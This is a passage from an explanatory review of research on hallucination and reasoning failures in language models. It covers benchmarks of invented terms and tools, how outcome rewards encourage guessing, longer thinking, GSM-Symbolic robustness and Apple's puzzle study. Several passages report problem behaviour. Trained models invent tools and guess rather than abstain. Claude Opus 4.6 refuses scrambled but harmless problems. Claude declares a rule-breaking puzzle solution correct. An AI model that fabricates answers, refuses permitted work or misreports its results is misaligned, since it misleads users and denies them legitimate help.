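| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 4% | 55% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 2% | 41% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 9% | 67% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 85% |

Most of these models usually recognised that a term was invented when asked directly whether it existed, but many still defined it when the question assumed it was real. Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than non-reasoning ones. Their results support this only weakly, because they did not compare the reasoning models with the versions those models were built from, and the highest rates in the table belong to Gemma 3, a non-reasoning model. Some of the models with the lowest rates also declined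 to answer more questions about real things.

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests for hallucination in models' actions rather than in their factual claims. Many models can call software tools, for example to look up the time or a restaurant's address. Yin and colleagues wrote requests that each need one of 296 tools, then gave the model either no tools or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A model fails if it invents the missing tool or misuses the irrelevant one.

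Their most informative experiment trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on tool use with the same data, reward and settings. Only one version had to write out its reasoning before acting.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Failures, no tool | Failures, irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to act directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
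| Trained to reason, then act | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is associated more with the reasoning step than with reinforcement learning itself. Their comparison is the closest these papers come to a controlled test of reasoning. But the version that reasoned also learned the training task far better, so it may have invented more tools because it had learned more thoroughly that calling one earns a reward. As evidence against this explanation, failures also rose when the researchers trained the model only on school mathematics, which involves no tools.

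Turning on thinking in an already trained model had a smaller effect. With no tool available, Qwen3-8B's failure rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, or about four more failures in 296 requests. With an irrelevant tool, it rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. Qwen3-32B's failure rate rose slightly in both cases.

### Why rewards for right answers encourage guessing

Adam Kalai and colleagues explain in the OpenAI paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate" how scoring can reward guessing. When a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0, as they do under plain accuracy, a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score.

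A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Choose a confidence threshold *t*, and let a correct answer earn 1 point and a wrong one cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a model with probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% likely to be right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 90% likely would gain 0.6. At exactly 75% it makes no difference.

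The same arithmetic applies during training. For example, a model might try one question 16 times, answering correctly 4 times, answering wrongly 8 times and abstaining 4 times. The table shows how DeepSeek's method scores these attempts.

| Attempt | Wrong answers earn 0 | Wrong answers cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.73 | +1.26 |
| Abstained | −0.58 | +0.70 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.98 |

Training with a plain outcome reward discourages "I don't know" as much as a false answer. Adding the penalty makes training encourage "I don't know" on this question, because only a third of the attempted answers were right.

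The argument also applies to standard models, so on its own it does not predict that reasoning models will hallucinate more. Reasoning training adds a long period of practice on problems that nearly all have answers, with a reward that never favours declining to answer. The Tülu 3 result fits this explanation well.

Li and Ng describe a further problem with outcome rewards, which is that learning is erratic when right answers are rare. If only one attempt in 100 is right, the training signal is almost always zero, and its standard deviation is about ten times its average. A model that always gives the same wrong answer receives no signal to change. This explains why training might fail to remove an error, but it is a less convincing explanation of why a model starts making new ones.

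Two groups tested different training signals. One, Li and Ng, added a process reward, using a program to check each sentence of a chain of thought against passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scored 1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it, and 0 if they did neither, as with "Wait". If an attempt reaches the right answer through a false statement, the method also reverses the training signal for that statement, so training makes the attempt as a whole more likely but the statement less likely.

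Li and Ng trained a base version of Qwen2.5-7B in this way on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems. Its score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, and from 65.2% to 89.5% on a set of school mathematics problems. It also beat a version trained on the same data with only the outcome reward. However, the method needs reliable reference passages for each question, and Li and Ng tried it only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

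Yin and colleagues rewarded abstention more directly. They trained their tool-using model on pairs of responses to prefer admitting that it lacked a tool over inventing one. Other pairs favoured using an available tool, so that the model would not refuse everything. Failures when no tool was available fell from 90.2% to 55.8% with this training, but only to 87.5% when the model was just instructed not to use tools it did not have. The training also lowered the model's score on its main task from 0.45 to 0.34.

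Yin and colleagues regard this trade-off as unavoidable under current methods, but their evidence from one technique on one small model is too limited to establish that. Li and Ng's method improved both mathematics and truthfulness. Google's Gemini 4 models, which combine wide knowledge with low hallucination rates, also suggest that the trade-off can be small.

### Longer thinking in the same model

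Comparing effort settings within one model avoids most of these difficulties, because the training stays the same. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) did this with 14 reasoning models in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, using SimpleQA and two other tests of factual knowledge, without web access. They told most of the models to answer only when sure. They define the hallucination rate as the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly.

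Longer thinking rarely improved accuracy. o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy barely changed. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort and did not improve beyond that. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained more, but mainly because the smallest thinking budgets cut them off before they had finished.

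Wrong answers often became more common. From the lowest setting to the highest, the hallucination rate on SimpleQA rose by about 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B. It fell by 4.4 points for xAI's Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for a distilled version of R1.

Zhao and colleagues found that 95.0% of GPT-OSS-20B's new hallucinations on SimpleQA with longer thinking were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Of the questions on which Grok-3 mini stopped hallucinating, it declined to answer 93.1% and answered the rest correctly. In both cases, longer thinking mainly changed how many questions the model attempted and did little to improve recall.

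In GPT-OSS-20B's chains of thought, a guess can turn into a fairly confident answer. In one chain, the model first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then made up supporting details and ended up fairly confident in the wrong year. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. As further evidence, they report that the eventual wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the chain at low reasoning effort and 17.2% at high effort. But the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer appeared later in terms of tokens. The model's repeated return to the same answer is better evidence for their interpretation.

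Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little from longer thinking. Nobody can deduce a stranger's birthday, so a model that did not learn it cannot work it out by thinking longer. This limits how much thinking can improve accuracy, though a model may still know things that it fails to recall at the first try. They accept that some thinking can be better than none, but find that the benefit soon levels off.

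PhantomBench gives the opposite result for one of the same models, GPT-OSS-20B, which hallucinated less about imaginary terms at medium effort than at low effort. Longer thinking may help a model detect that a name is unfamiliar, a clue that is missing when the question is about a real but obscure person. The results may also differ because the rates are not fully comparable, since Jung and Gonen left out responses that never reached a final answer, and these were common at higher effort settings.

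Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, tested the effect of thinking on tasks where the model is given the relevant information. A hallucination here is any claim that contradicts the known state of a simulated world. The tasks used chess positions, records of commands typed into a computer terminal, and small grid maps with doors, fires and floods. The table shows hallucination rates across all questions unless it specifies a single category.

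| Task | Model | No thinking | Medium | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid maps | GPT-5.5 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Grid maps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2% | 7.7% | 8.1% |
| Grid maps, causal questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% | 24.0% | 27.1% |
| Terminal records | GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| Terminal records | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.8% | 17.8% | 13.8% |
| Chess | GPT-5.5 | 48.3% | 0.3% | |
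| Chess | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.7% | 19.8% | |

On the grid maps, thinking did not change GPT-5.5's error rate and slightly increased Sonnet's. Almost all of Sonnet's increase came from causal questions, which are about what will happen next, such as which squares will still be passable after a flood has risen for several steps. Its error rates on the other kinds of question changed by less than one point between no thinking and the highest setting. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate events. Many researchers would call the resulting mistakes reasoning errors, since they don't come from recalling a fact incorrectly.

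Thinking helped a great deal on chess and the terminal records. The size of the gain is uncertain, because Liu and colleagues allowed up to 16,000 tokens to thinking models and only 256 to the others. Even so, Sonnet's accuracy on the terminal records kept improving as its thinking budget grew.

The exception was questions about the terminal records where the correct answer was "cannot determine". GPT-5.5 got 19.2% of these wrong without thinking, 23.1% at medium effort and 15.7% at high effort. There were only about 100 such questions, so each change amounts to a handful of answers and doesn't clearly show whether longer thinking makes GPT-5.5 better or worse at answering "cannot determine" when it should.

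### Why the findings conflict, and which ones cover recent models

Hu and colleagues describe the effect of complete training recipes on hallucination as an open debate. Much of the disagreement disappears when the tasks are considered separately. Thinking helps with chess and terminal questions, whose answers a model can work out. Questions about obscure facts require recall, and on these thinking mainly changes how often a model attempts an answer. A measure such as accuracy can then improve even as the model makes more false statements.

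The training recipe explains some of the remaining variation in results. Most of the worst results come from models trained by distillation or by reinforcement learning alone, and few widely used products rely on either. Size may matter too, since the small Qwen model lost about 30 points on TruthfulQA after distillation, while the much larger R1 scored only about 8 points below V3. But small models don't always get worse, as a 9-billion-parameter model trained with the complete recipe improved in Yao and colleagues' tests. Whether developers rewarded models for declining to answer probably matters more than size, although developers seldom publish enough detail to check.

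The evidence on reasoning training comes mainly from open models of 2024 and 2025, because outsiders need a version of the model from before that training to measure its effect. Nobody has published such a test for the leading models of 2026. On PhantomBench, Gemini 3.6 Flash hallucinated more than 3.5 Flash on most types of question, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

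Evidence on thinking time is more recent. HalluWorld's budget tests used GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from an earlier generation than the current flagships. Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer model, has a higher hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience at high effort than at medium. Zhao and colleagues found the same direction of change in most of OpenAI's 2025 models.

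## What kinds of reasoning failure does the Caltech and Stanford review describe?

The review describes failures in everyday judgement, in logic and mathematics, and in reasoning about the physical world. Its examples come mostly from models released before 2025. In tests from 2026, the strongest models handle reworded problems fairly well, but even the best miscount a row of identical items if it is long enough.

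In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) brought together research that had mostly looked at one kind of failure at a time, hoping to find common causes and remedies. They ran no experiments of their own. They define a reasoning failure as a response that departs significantly from the expected logical coherence, relevance or factual correctness. Read literally, this definition covers any false statement, but they discuss hallucination only in an appendix on failures other than reasoning.

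### How the review sorts failures

One way the review classifies failures is by type of reasoning. Informal reasoning is the intuitive judgement people use in everyday and social life. Formal reasoning follows explicit rules, as in logic, mathematics and programming. Embodied reasoning concerns objects, space and movement.

The other axis is the type of failure. A fundamental failure comes from a model's design or training and appears in many kinds of task. An application-specific limitation belongs to a particular field. A robustness failure occurs when a model answers a question correctly but gets a trivially different version wrong.

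| | Fundamental | Application-specific | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal | Losing track of recent information | Misjudging what other people believe | A new answer when a moral question is reworded |
| Formal | Failing to reverse a known fact | Failing on certain types of word problem | A wrong answer when only names or numbers change |
| Embodied | Not knowing how objects behave | Failing at physics problems | A different robot plan when the instruction is rephrased |

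Song and colleagues describe the categories on each axis as mutually exclusive, but they classify cognitive biases as both a fundamental failure and a robustness problem. The failure types work better as overlapping labels, since more than one can apply to the same mistake.

### Memory, bias and other people's beliefs

Working memory is the ability to hold information briefly while using it. In one test, a model reads a series of letters and must respond "m" whenever a letter matches the one two places earlier. In the series Z, X, Z, Q, X, only the third letter matches, but models marked the fourth. Models also show interference, in which earlier information disrupts their recall of a later update.

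Some researchers think these failures occur because attention, the mechanism that weighs the earlier parts of a text, is spread too thinly in complex tasks. Others blame next-word training, which favours a likely continuation over a carefully reasoned one. Proposed remedies include having the model write out intermediate steps and training it on text with deliberate distractions.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, tested for interference in reasoning models by putting several unrelated competition problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. All five open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on a problem when others came before it. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 held up better, though the researchers tested them only with three earlier problems. Interference therefore persists in open reasoning models but seems to have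 shrunk in the leading ones. In the open models the researchers could inspect, 10% to 16.5% of attention in the middle and late layers went to the earlier problems. This fits their explanation that such attention causes the errors, but doesn't prove it.

Biases can change a model's answer when the facts stay the same. Suppose person A spends 3, 2 and 4 hours on home maintenance and person B spends 5, 1 and 3, so that both spend 9. Because of a framing effect, models tend to answer "more" when asked whether B spends more time than A, and "less" when asked whether B spends less. In anchoring, a number in the question pulls the answer towards it. After a question about spending more than 87% of a marketing budget on social media, models chose figures close to 87%. The order of information or options in a prompt also affects the answer.

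Song and colleagues give three causes for these biases. Models learn from human writing, which contains the same biases. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so order matters whatever the training data. Developers also train models on ratings from people, who are biased too. Better data, training against biased associations, and careful prompts can all help, but a bias that disappears in one setting often comes back in another.

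Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. In one story, Sam finds a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 gave a 95% probability that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate. Newer models, including GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1-mini, solve many standard tests of this kind. They have more trouble using a person's beliefs to predict what that person will do. In another story, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a shop, and the crisps inside are mouldy. Models correctly answer that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but they then often predict that she will report it instead of paying.

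Song and colleagues attribute these errors to how models are designed and trained and to their lack of physical and social experience. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helps somewhat, but they call for research into deeper causes. Some of the social examples are debatable. In one, a friend jokes that Peter is the reason their group keeps losing at video games. The correct answer in the key is for Peter to tease the friend back, and a model got it wrong by choosing an apology and a promise to improve, though plenty of people would apologise too.

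### Reversing one fact and combining two

GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked who Pfeiffer's son was, it answered that it did not have that information. Researchers often summarise this failure, the reversal curse, as learning "A is B" but not "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this shorthand is misleading, because not every such sentence can be reversed. Every spaniel is a dog, for example, but not every dog is a spaniel. In a fair test, a model learns that A stands in some relation to B, such as "has as mother", and is then asked for A using the inverse relation, "has as son".

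The usual explanation is the order in which training text presents facts. A sentence that names Tom Cruise before his mother trains the model to predict her name from his, but not his from hers. The standard remedy is therefore to add reversed or rearranged versions of facts to the training data.

Two papers from 2026 suggest the problem persists. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods in which a model fills in hidden words anywhere in a sentence. These methods made models better at reversing facts, but only when training required them to predict the name that came first in the original fact. The models seemed to store the two directions of a fact as separate entries.

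*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports that training a model to reason before answering also helped. In a successful attempt, the model recalled a candidate, checked that person's description against the question, and answered once the two matched. This replaces a backward lookup with a forward one, but it works only if the model recalls the right candidate. The model still did worse than one that had the facts in its prompt, so giving the model a search tool should avoid much of the difficulty.

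Models can also have two facts and fail to combine them. In one test, a prompt described three families, including one in which John is the father of Paul and Paul is the father of Ben. When asked who John's grandson is, the model gave Ben a probability of 33%, and the grandsons in the other families, Mark and Max, 32% and 31%. In another test, a model correctly answered that tan 90° does not exist and found the tangent of another angle in a right-angled triangle. But when asked for the tangent of the right angle itself, it answered 24/7.

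Song and colleagues attribute this failure to a lack of overall planning, and cite work that traces some cases to faulty attention in a model's middle layers. The simplest remedy is to write out the intermediate step, as reasoning models do. To find John's grandson, for example, a model that has written "John's son is Paul" only has to find Paul's son.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested three models on chains in which each item points to the next. The models could handle this and similar step-by-step tasks at lengths up to several times that of the longest row of items they could count. Simple composition therefore seems to have become much less of a problem when a model can write down its steps. The triangle problem is harder in one respect, because the model has to work out which facts to combine.

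### Counting and arithmetic

In the review's counting example, a model counts three a's in "a a b b a c c d a", which has four. Song and colleagues cite possible causes including that models receive text as tokens rather than letters, how they represent position, and what their training data contains. Fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning help, but neither has made counting reliable. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small standard models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families still scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing on counting. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly gave the same answer, typically "1", whatever the word.

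Dai and Fan ran a much larger test on 205 models. They gave each model rows of identical items, such as a's separated by commas, and asked how many there were. They defined a model's counting capacity as the longest row it could usually count exactly. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Accuracy stayed close to perfect up to a model's capacity and then collapsed over a narrow range. Beyond that capacity, some answers were off by exactly 100, and others were round numbers.

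In 77 models that the researchers could test with reasoning on and off, the median change in capacity from reasoning was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan attribute this to a lack of landmarks. A model can write "25 so far", but in a row of identical items nothing marks where the twenty-fifth was. Reasoning improved performance severalfold when the task was to track moving objects, which gives the model something to name at each step.

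Models therefore still miscount, though usually at lengths well beyond nine letters. The limit also depends on the symbols: one leading model could count 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). A program can count perfectly if it receives the right text, but when Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a row into a tool, both made mistakes beyond a few hundred items. Few people need to count hundreds of identical symbols, and Dai and Fan leave open whether the same weakness harms longer and more ordinary work.

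Models' arithmetic without tools gets less reliable as the numbers grow, especially in multiplication. Models have particular trouble with the middle digits, and they find the first digit of a product more easily than the last. For a person, the last digit is easier, since in 62 × 41 = 2,542 it depends only on 2 × 1. A rough estimate such as 60 × 40 = 2,400 can give the first digit, so the pattern suggests that models estimate instead of following the usual procedure.

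One remedy for arithmetic errors is to train models to write the answer backwards, starting with the units digit, so that they work out each carry before they need it. Song and colleagues also list training on detailed worked steps, but note that most developers now rely on external tools for arithmetic.

### Physical and visual reasoning

Some of the physical reasoning failures involve no pictures. Models correctly answered that a light bulb inside a house is not bigger than the house, but gave the same answer when the prompt placed the house inside the bulb. ChatGPT correctly gave the acceleration of a thrown teddy bear at its highest point as 9.8 m/s² downwards, but also claimed that no net force acted on it, which would mean no acceleration.

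In one visual example, a model described a person skating on a wooden floor as skating on ice. Song and colleagues suggest that models learn too little from text about how objects behave and rely too much on familiar scenes when interpreting images. The proposed remedies are training on physics data and more balanced images, and giving models simulators to test their predictions. When a model controls a robot, feedback after each action helps it correct a bad plan.

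Another of the review's examples shows how quickly such evidence can become outdated. On seven simple questions about pictures, such as whether two circles overlap or how many squares there are, Claude 3 Sonnet got none right and its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got all seven. Seven questions are too few to measure either model's ability. Vision is also still the main source of errors on *Humanity's First Exam*, a late-2026 test of questions that people find easy.

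### Changing the wording but not the logic

Robustness tests ask whether a model can solve a problem or only a familiar version of it. They are easiest to build from mathematical word problems, in four steps:

1. Take a problem and replace its names and numbers with slots.
2. Set limits on each slot so that the answer stays a whole number and the arithmetic stays about equally hard.
3. Write the solution as a formula, fill the slots at random many times, and calculate each correct answer.
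4. Compare the model's accuracy on the new versions with its accuracy on the original.

In one problem, for example, Sophia can peel 10 shrimps a minute and sauté 20 in 5 minutes. How long will it take her to peel and sauté 100? Peeling takes 100 ÷ 10 = 10 minutes, and sautéing five batches takes 5 × 5 = 25, so the answer is 35 minutes. In another version, Claire can peel 12 onions a minute and sauté 40 in 15 minutes, and she has 120 to do. The same steps give 10 + 3 × 15 = 55 minutes. A model that gets only the first version right has not shown that it can solve the problem in general. Researchers also reorder the options in multiple-choice questions and rename functions in programming tasks.

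The best-known study of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024). The researchers turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They made a second set by adding a clause that didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The table shows accuracy for five of the 25 models tested.

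| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. The middle column is weak evidence for this, because GPT-4o hardly changed and o1-mini and Llama 3 did slightly better on the new versions. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that the statistical test behind the claim treats a model's score on the original 100 questions as exact, when that score also depends on luck. A model with a true accuracy of 93% would get at least 96 out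 of 100 right about one time in six. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but they defend their own assumptions.

Chance cannot explain the falls of about 19 to 65 points in the last column, but the questions themselves might. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a repeat of the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its irrelevant clauses, so the experimenters had Opus 4.6 write new ones, which reproduced the large fall. They then used GPT-5.5 to check 945 of the new questions, and it classified only 117 of the added clauses as irrelevant. In one rejected clause, three of a basketball player's three-point shots had really been worth two points each, which could change the score. On the 117 remaining questions, accuracy fell by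 no more than 2 points, which chance could explain.

GPT-4o was in both experiments, so its better result must come from the questions rather than from progress in AI. But the filter may have kept the clauses that are easiest for language models to ignore, and 117 questions are too few to rule out a fall of a few points. Ambiguity also doesn't explain every error in Apple's paper. One question gave current prices, asked how much to pay now, and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year before. The model o1-preview wrongly took 10% off the shopping bill.

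Random rewording can also miss a model's weak points. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) searched each template for the names and numbers most likely to cause an error. They looked for versions on which the model's internal activity differed most from its activity when it answered correctly. These versions lowered accuracy by up to five times as much as random ones. Because the search targeted worst cases, its results do not estimate how often users will meet a failure. The researchers also tested only older open models (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4).

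Having a model write and run a program to solve the problem does not seem to help. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared this approach with ordinary written reasoning on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems. Written reasoning lost slightly less accuracy when the problems changed, though the difference was not statistically significant. Running a program removes arithmetic mistakes, but the model still has to turn the word problem into the right calculation.

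Golikov and colleagues tested newer models with more drastic changes, disguising competition problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order or writing the text back and forth across a grid. They usually told the model how to decode the result. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 47% for an open Qwen3 model and 53% for the smallest Nemotron. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer, perhaps because its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack. Responses longer than 32,000 tokens counted as wrong, so some of the open models may have reached that limit while decoding.

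Sensitivity to wording has therefore shrunk greatly in the leading models but has not disappeared. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on one set of problems when the text ran along the grid's rows and 65% when it ran down the columns.

### Marcus's reading and the authors' own

The review is a good guide to what can go wrong, but not to how often it does. Song and colleagues give no overall error rate, and because they collected papers about failures, they were bound to find failures in every area. They acknowledge that the research may over-represent some kinds of failure and that it has neglected long conversations and other interactive uses.

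Most of the evidence is also old. Song and colleagues presented an earlier version, *A Survey on Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2025), at a workshop, and many of their examples use GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o. They cite some work on reasoning models, including Apple's puzzle study and a criticism of its design. In one of the few examples with a reasoning model, a man with a salary of $6,000 spends two thirds on rent, donates three quarters of the rest and gives his daughter $700, which is $200 more than he has left. A standard model answered −$200 without pointing out the inconsistency, while the reasoning model wrote more than 14,000 tokens and repeatedly reversed itself.

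The word "fundamental" calls for particular caution because it implies that a failure comes from the way models work and should persist until that changes. Counting errors fit this description fairly well, but errors in combining two facts fit it less well, because writing out intermediate steps helps so much without any change to the models' design.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, takes the review as proof that even the latest reasoning systems have major problems. Marcus, who has criticised this approach to AI for more than a decade, urges the industry to look for alternatives to language models. He discloses that Goodman once worked at his start-up. The review supports his point that the problems are varied, but it is much weaker evidence about the latest systems because it covers few of them.

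The review does not try to settle whether language models reason as people do. In Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, Song calls the models' progress extraordinary and expects them to be part of any human-level AI. But he doubts that making them bigger will fix every failure, and suggests that new designs and closer links to structured reasoning and the physical world may be necessary. Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute goes further in the same article, arguing that a chain of thought is only next-word prediction made to look like reasoning.

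Song also told Live Science that benchmarks "need to evolve" but are not flawed. In the review, he and his co-authors recommend a permanent collection of known failures, which researchers would update and use to test each new model. They would keep some questions private and take others from annual competitions, so that developers could not train on them in advance.

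## What did Apple's puzzle study show, and how well do the objections hold?

Apple's researchers found that reasoning models from early 2025 solved small puzzles but failed almost completely once the same puzzles passed a certain size. Some of those failures don't count because the puzzle had no solution or the answer was too long for the model to write out, but the rest are real. Many of the real failures look like mistakes in carrying out a long procedure, which are likely even when the error rate per step is low. Systems that write a program, or that take one step at a time and check it, have since solved much larger versions.

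### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues asked whether reasoning models were really better at hard problems or had just seen more of the test questions. Mirzadeh had earlier led the *GSM-Symbolic* study of reworded word problems. The researchers published the paper in June 2025 and revised it in November to answer critics.

Apple's researchers first compared reasoning and standard models on mathematics problems, giving both the same total number of tokens. The two did about equally well on an older set of problems. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 edition of an American competition, and their lead was larger on the 2025 edition. The lead might have grown because the 2025 problems were harder, although human contestants scored higher that year, or because the models had trained on the older problems. The researchers could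 not tell which explanation was right from mathematics tests, so they turned to puzzles whose size they could control.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding or jumping forwards | 24 for 4 of each colour |
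| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for 3 pairs and a boat for two |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks |

The number of moves required grows fastest in the Tower of Hanoi. To move three disks, a player moves the top two to the spare peg (3 moves), moves the largest disk (1 move) and puts the other two back on top (3 moves), for a total of 7. Each extra disk doubles the total and adds one, so *n* disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

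Most of the experiments compared a reasoning model with its standard counterpart, either Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off or DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The researchers also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model distilled from R1. They collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator played out each list of moves. A single illegal move made the answer wrong, but the solution did not have to be the shortest.

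### What happened as the puzzles grew

On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On the largest, both kinds scored zero, though the reasoning models reached larger sizes before failing. Shojaee and colleagues call this fall to near zero past a certain puzzle size an accuracy collapse.

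In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and almost none with nine disks. The first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 or 50 of the 255 required for eight disks.

The number of moves did not predict which puzzles would be hard. Claude solved the 31-move Hanoi puzzle almost every time, but in River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, it typically went wrong by the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few solutions, a version of the wider claim that models match patterns from their training data. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, offers a simpler explanation: a player can work out each Hanoi move with very little effort, while some shorter puzzles require a search through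 many possibilities.

The models' chains of thought grew with the size of the puzzle up to a point, then got shorter as the models approached the collapse, although most were far below the token limit. The drop in length was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

In another experiment, the researchers included a solution procedure in the prompt for Hanoi and Checker Jumping. They expected this to improve accuracy, since following a method should be easier than inventing one. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Mirzadeh told Gary Marcus that he considered this result central, and Marcus quotes him in a June 2025 article.

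The result is stronger for Hanoi than for Checker Jumping. The Hanoi prompt gave the standard method, which determines every move. The Checker Jumping prompt described a search that tries every possible slide and jump and backs up whenever it gets stuck, so a model following it would still have to find the solution by trial and error. The researchers added Checker Jumping to show that the Hanoi result was not limited to one famous puzzle, but the added test doesn't measure whether a model can follow prescribed steps.

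### Where correct solutions appeared in the working

Claude's chains of thought were visible, so Shojaee and colleagues extracted every complete list of moves from them. They ran each list through the simulator and recorded its position in the chain.

| Puzzle size | Hanoi disks | Where correct solutions appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 to 4 | Early, with wrong ones often following |
| Medium | 5 to 7 | Mostly late, after wrong ones |
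| Large | 8 or more | Almost nowhere |

Researchers call the first pattern overthinking. In one reasoning chain about a two-disk puzzle, Claude found the correct three moves at once, then went over the same solution six more times, partly to check whether it had read the question correctly.

The researchers' counting method may exaggerate this pattern, because they kept only the first copy of any repeated list of moves. A small Hanoi puzzle has one shortest solution, so if Claude found it early and kept repeating it, the repeats were dropped while any different, wrong attempts stayed in the data. Accuracy would then seem to fall as the reasoning went on, even if Claude never abandoned the right answer. The repetition still wasted tokens, but the falling accuracy is weaker evidence that longer thinking led Claude to wrong answers.

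This problem doesn't affect the large puzzles, because there were hardly any correct solutions to count. Claude often settled on an early wrong attempt and used up its remaining tokens without recovering.

In a River Crossing example with two pairs, Claude made mistakes when checking moves. It rejected several legal positions as violations of the rule about actors and agents. It then accepted a crossing that did break the rule, which put the first actor on the far bank with the second agent while the first agent was still on the near bank, and marked the solution correct. The prompt had included a valid solution for two pairs as an example of the answer format.

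### Puzzles that had no solution

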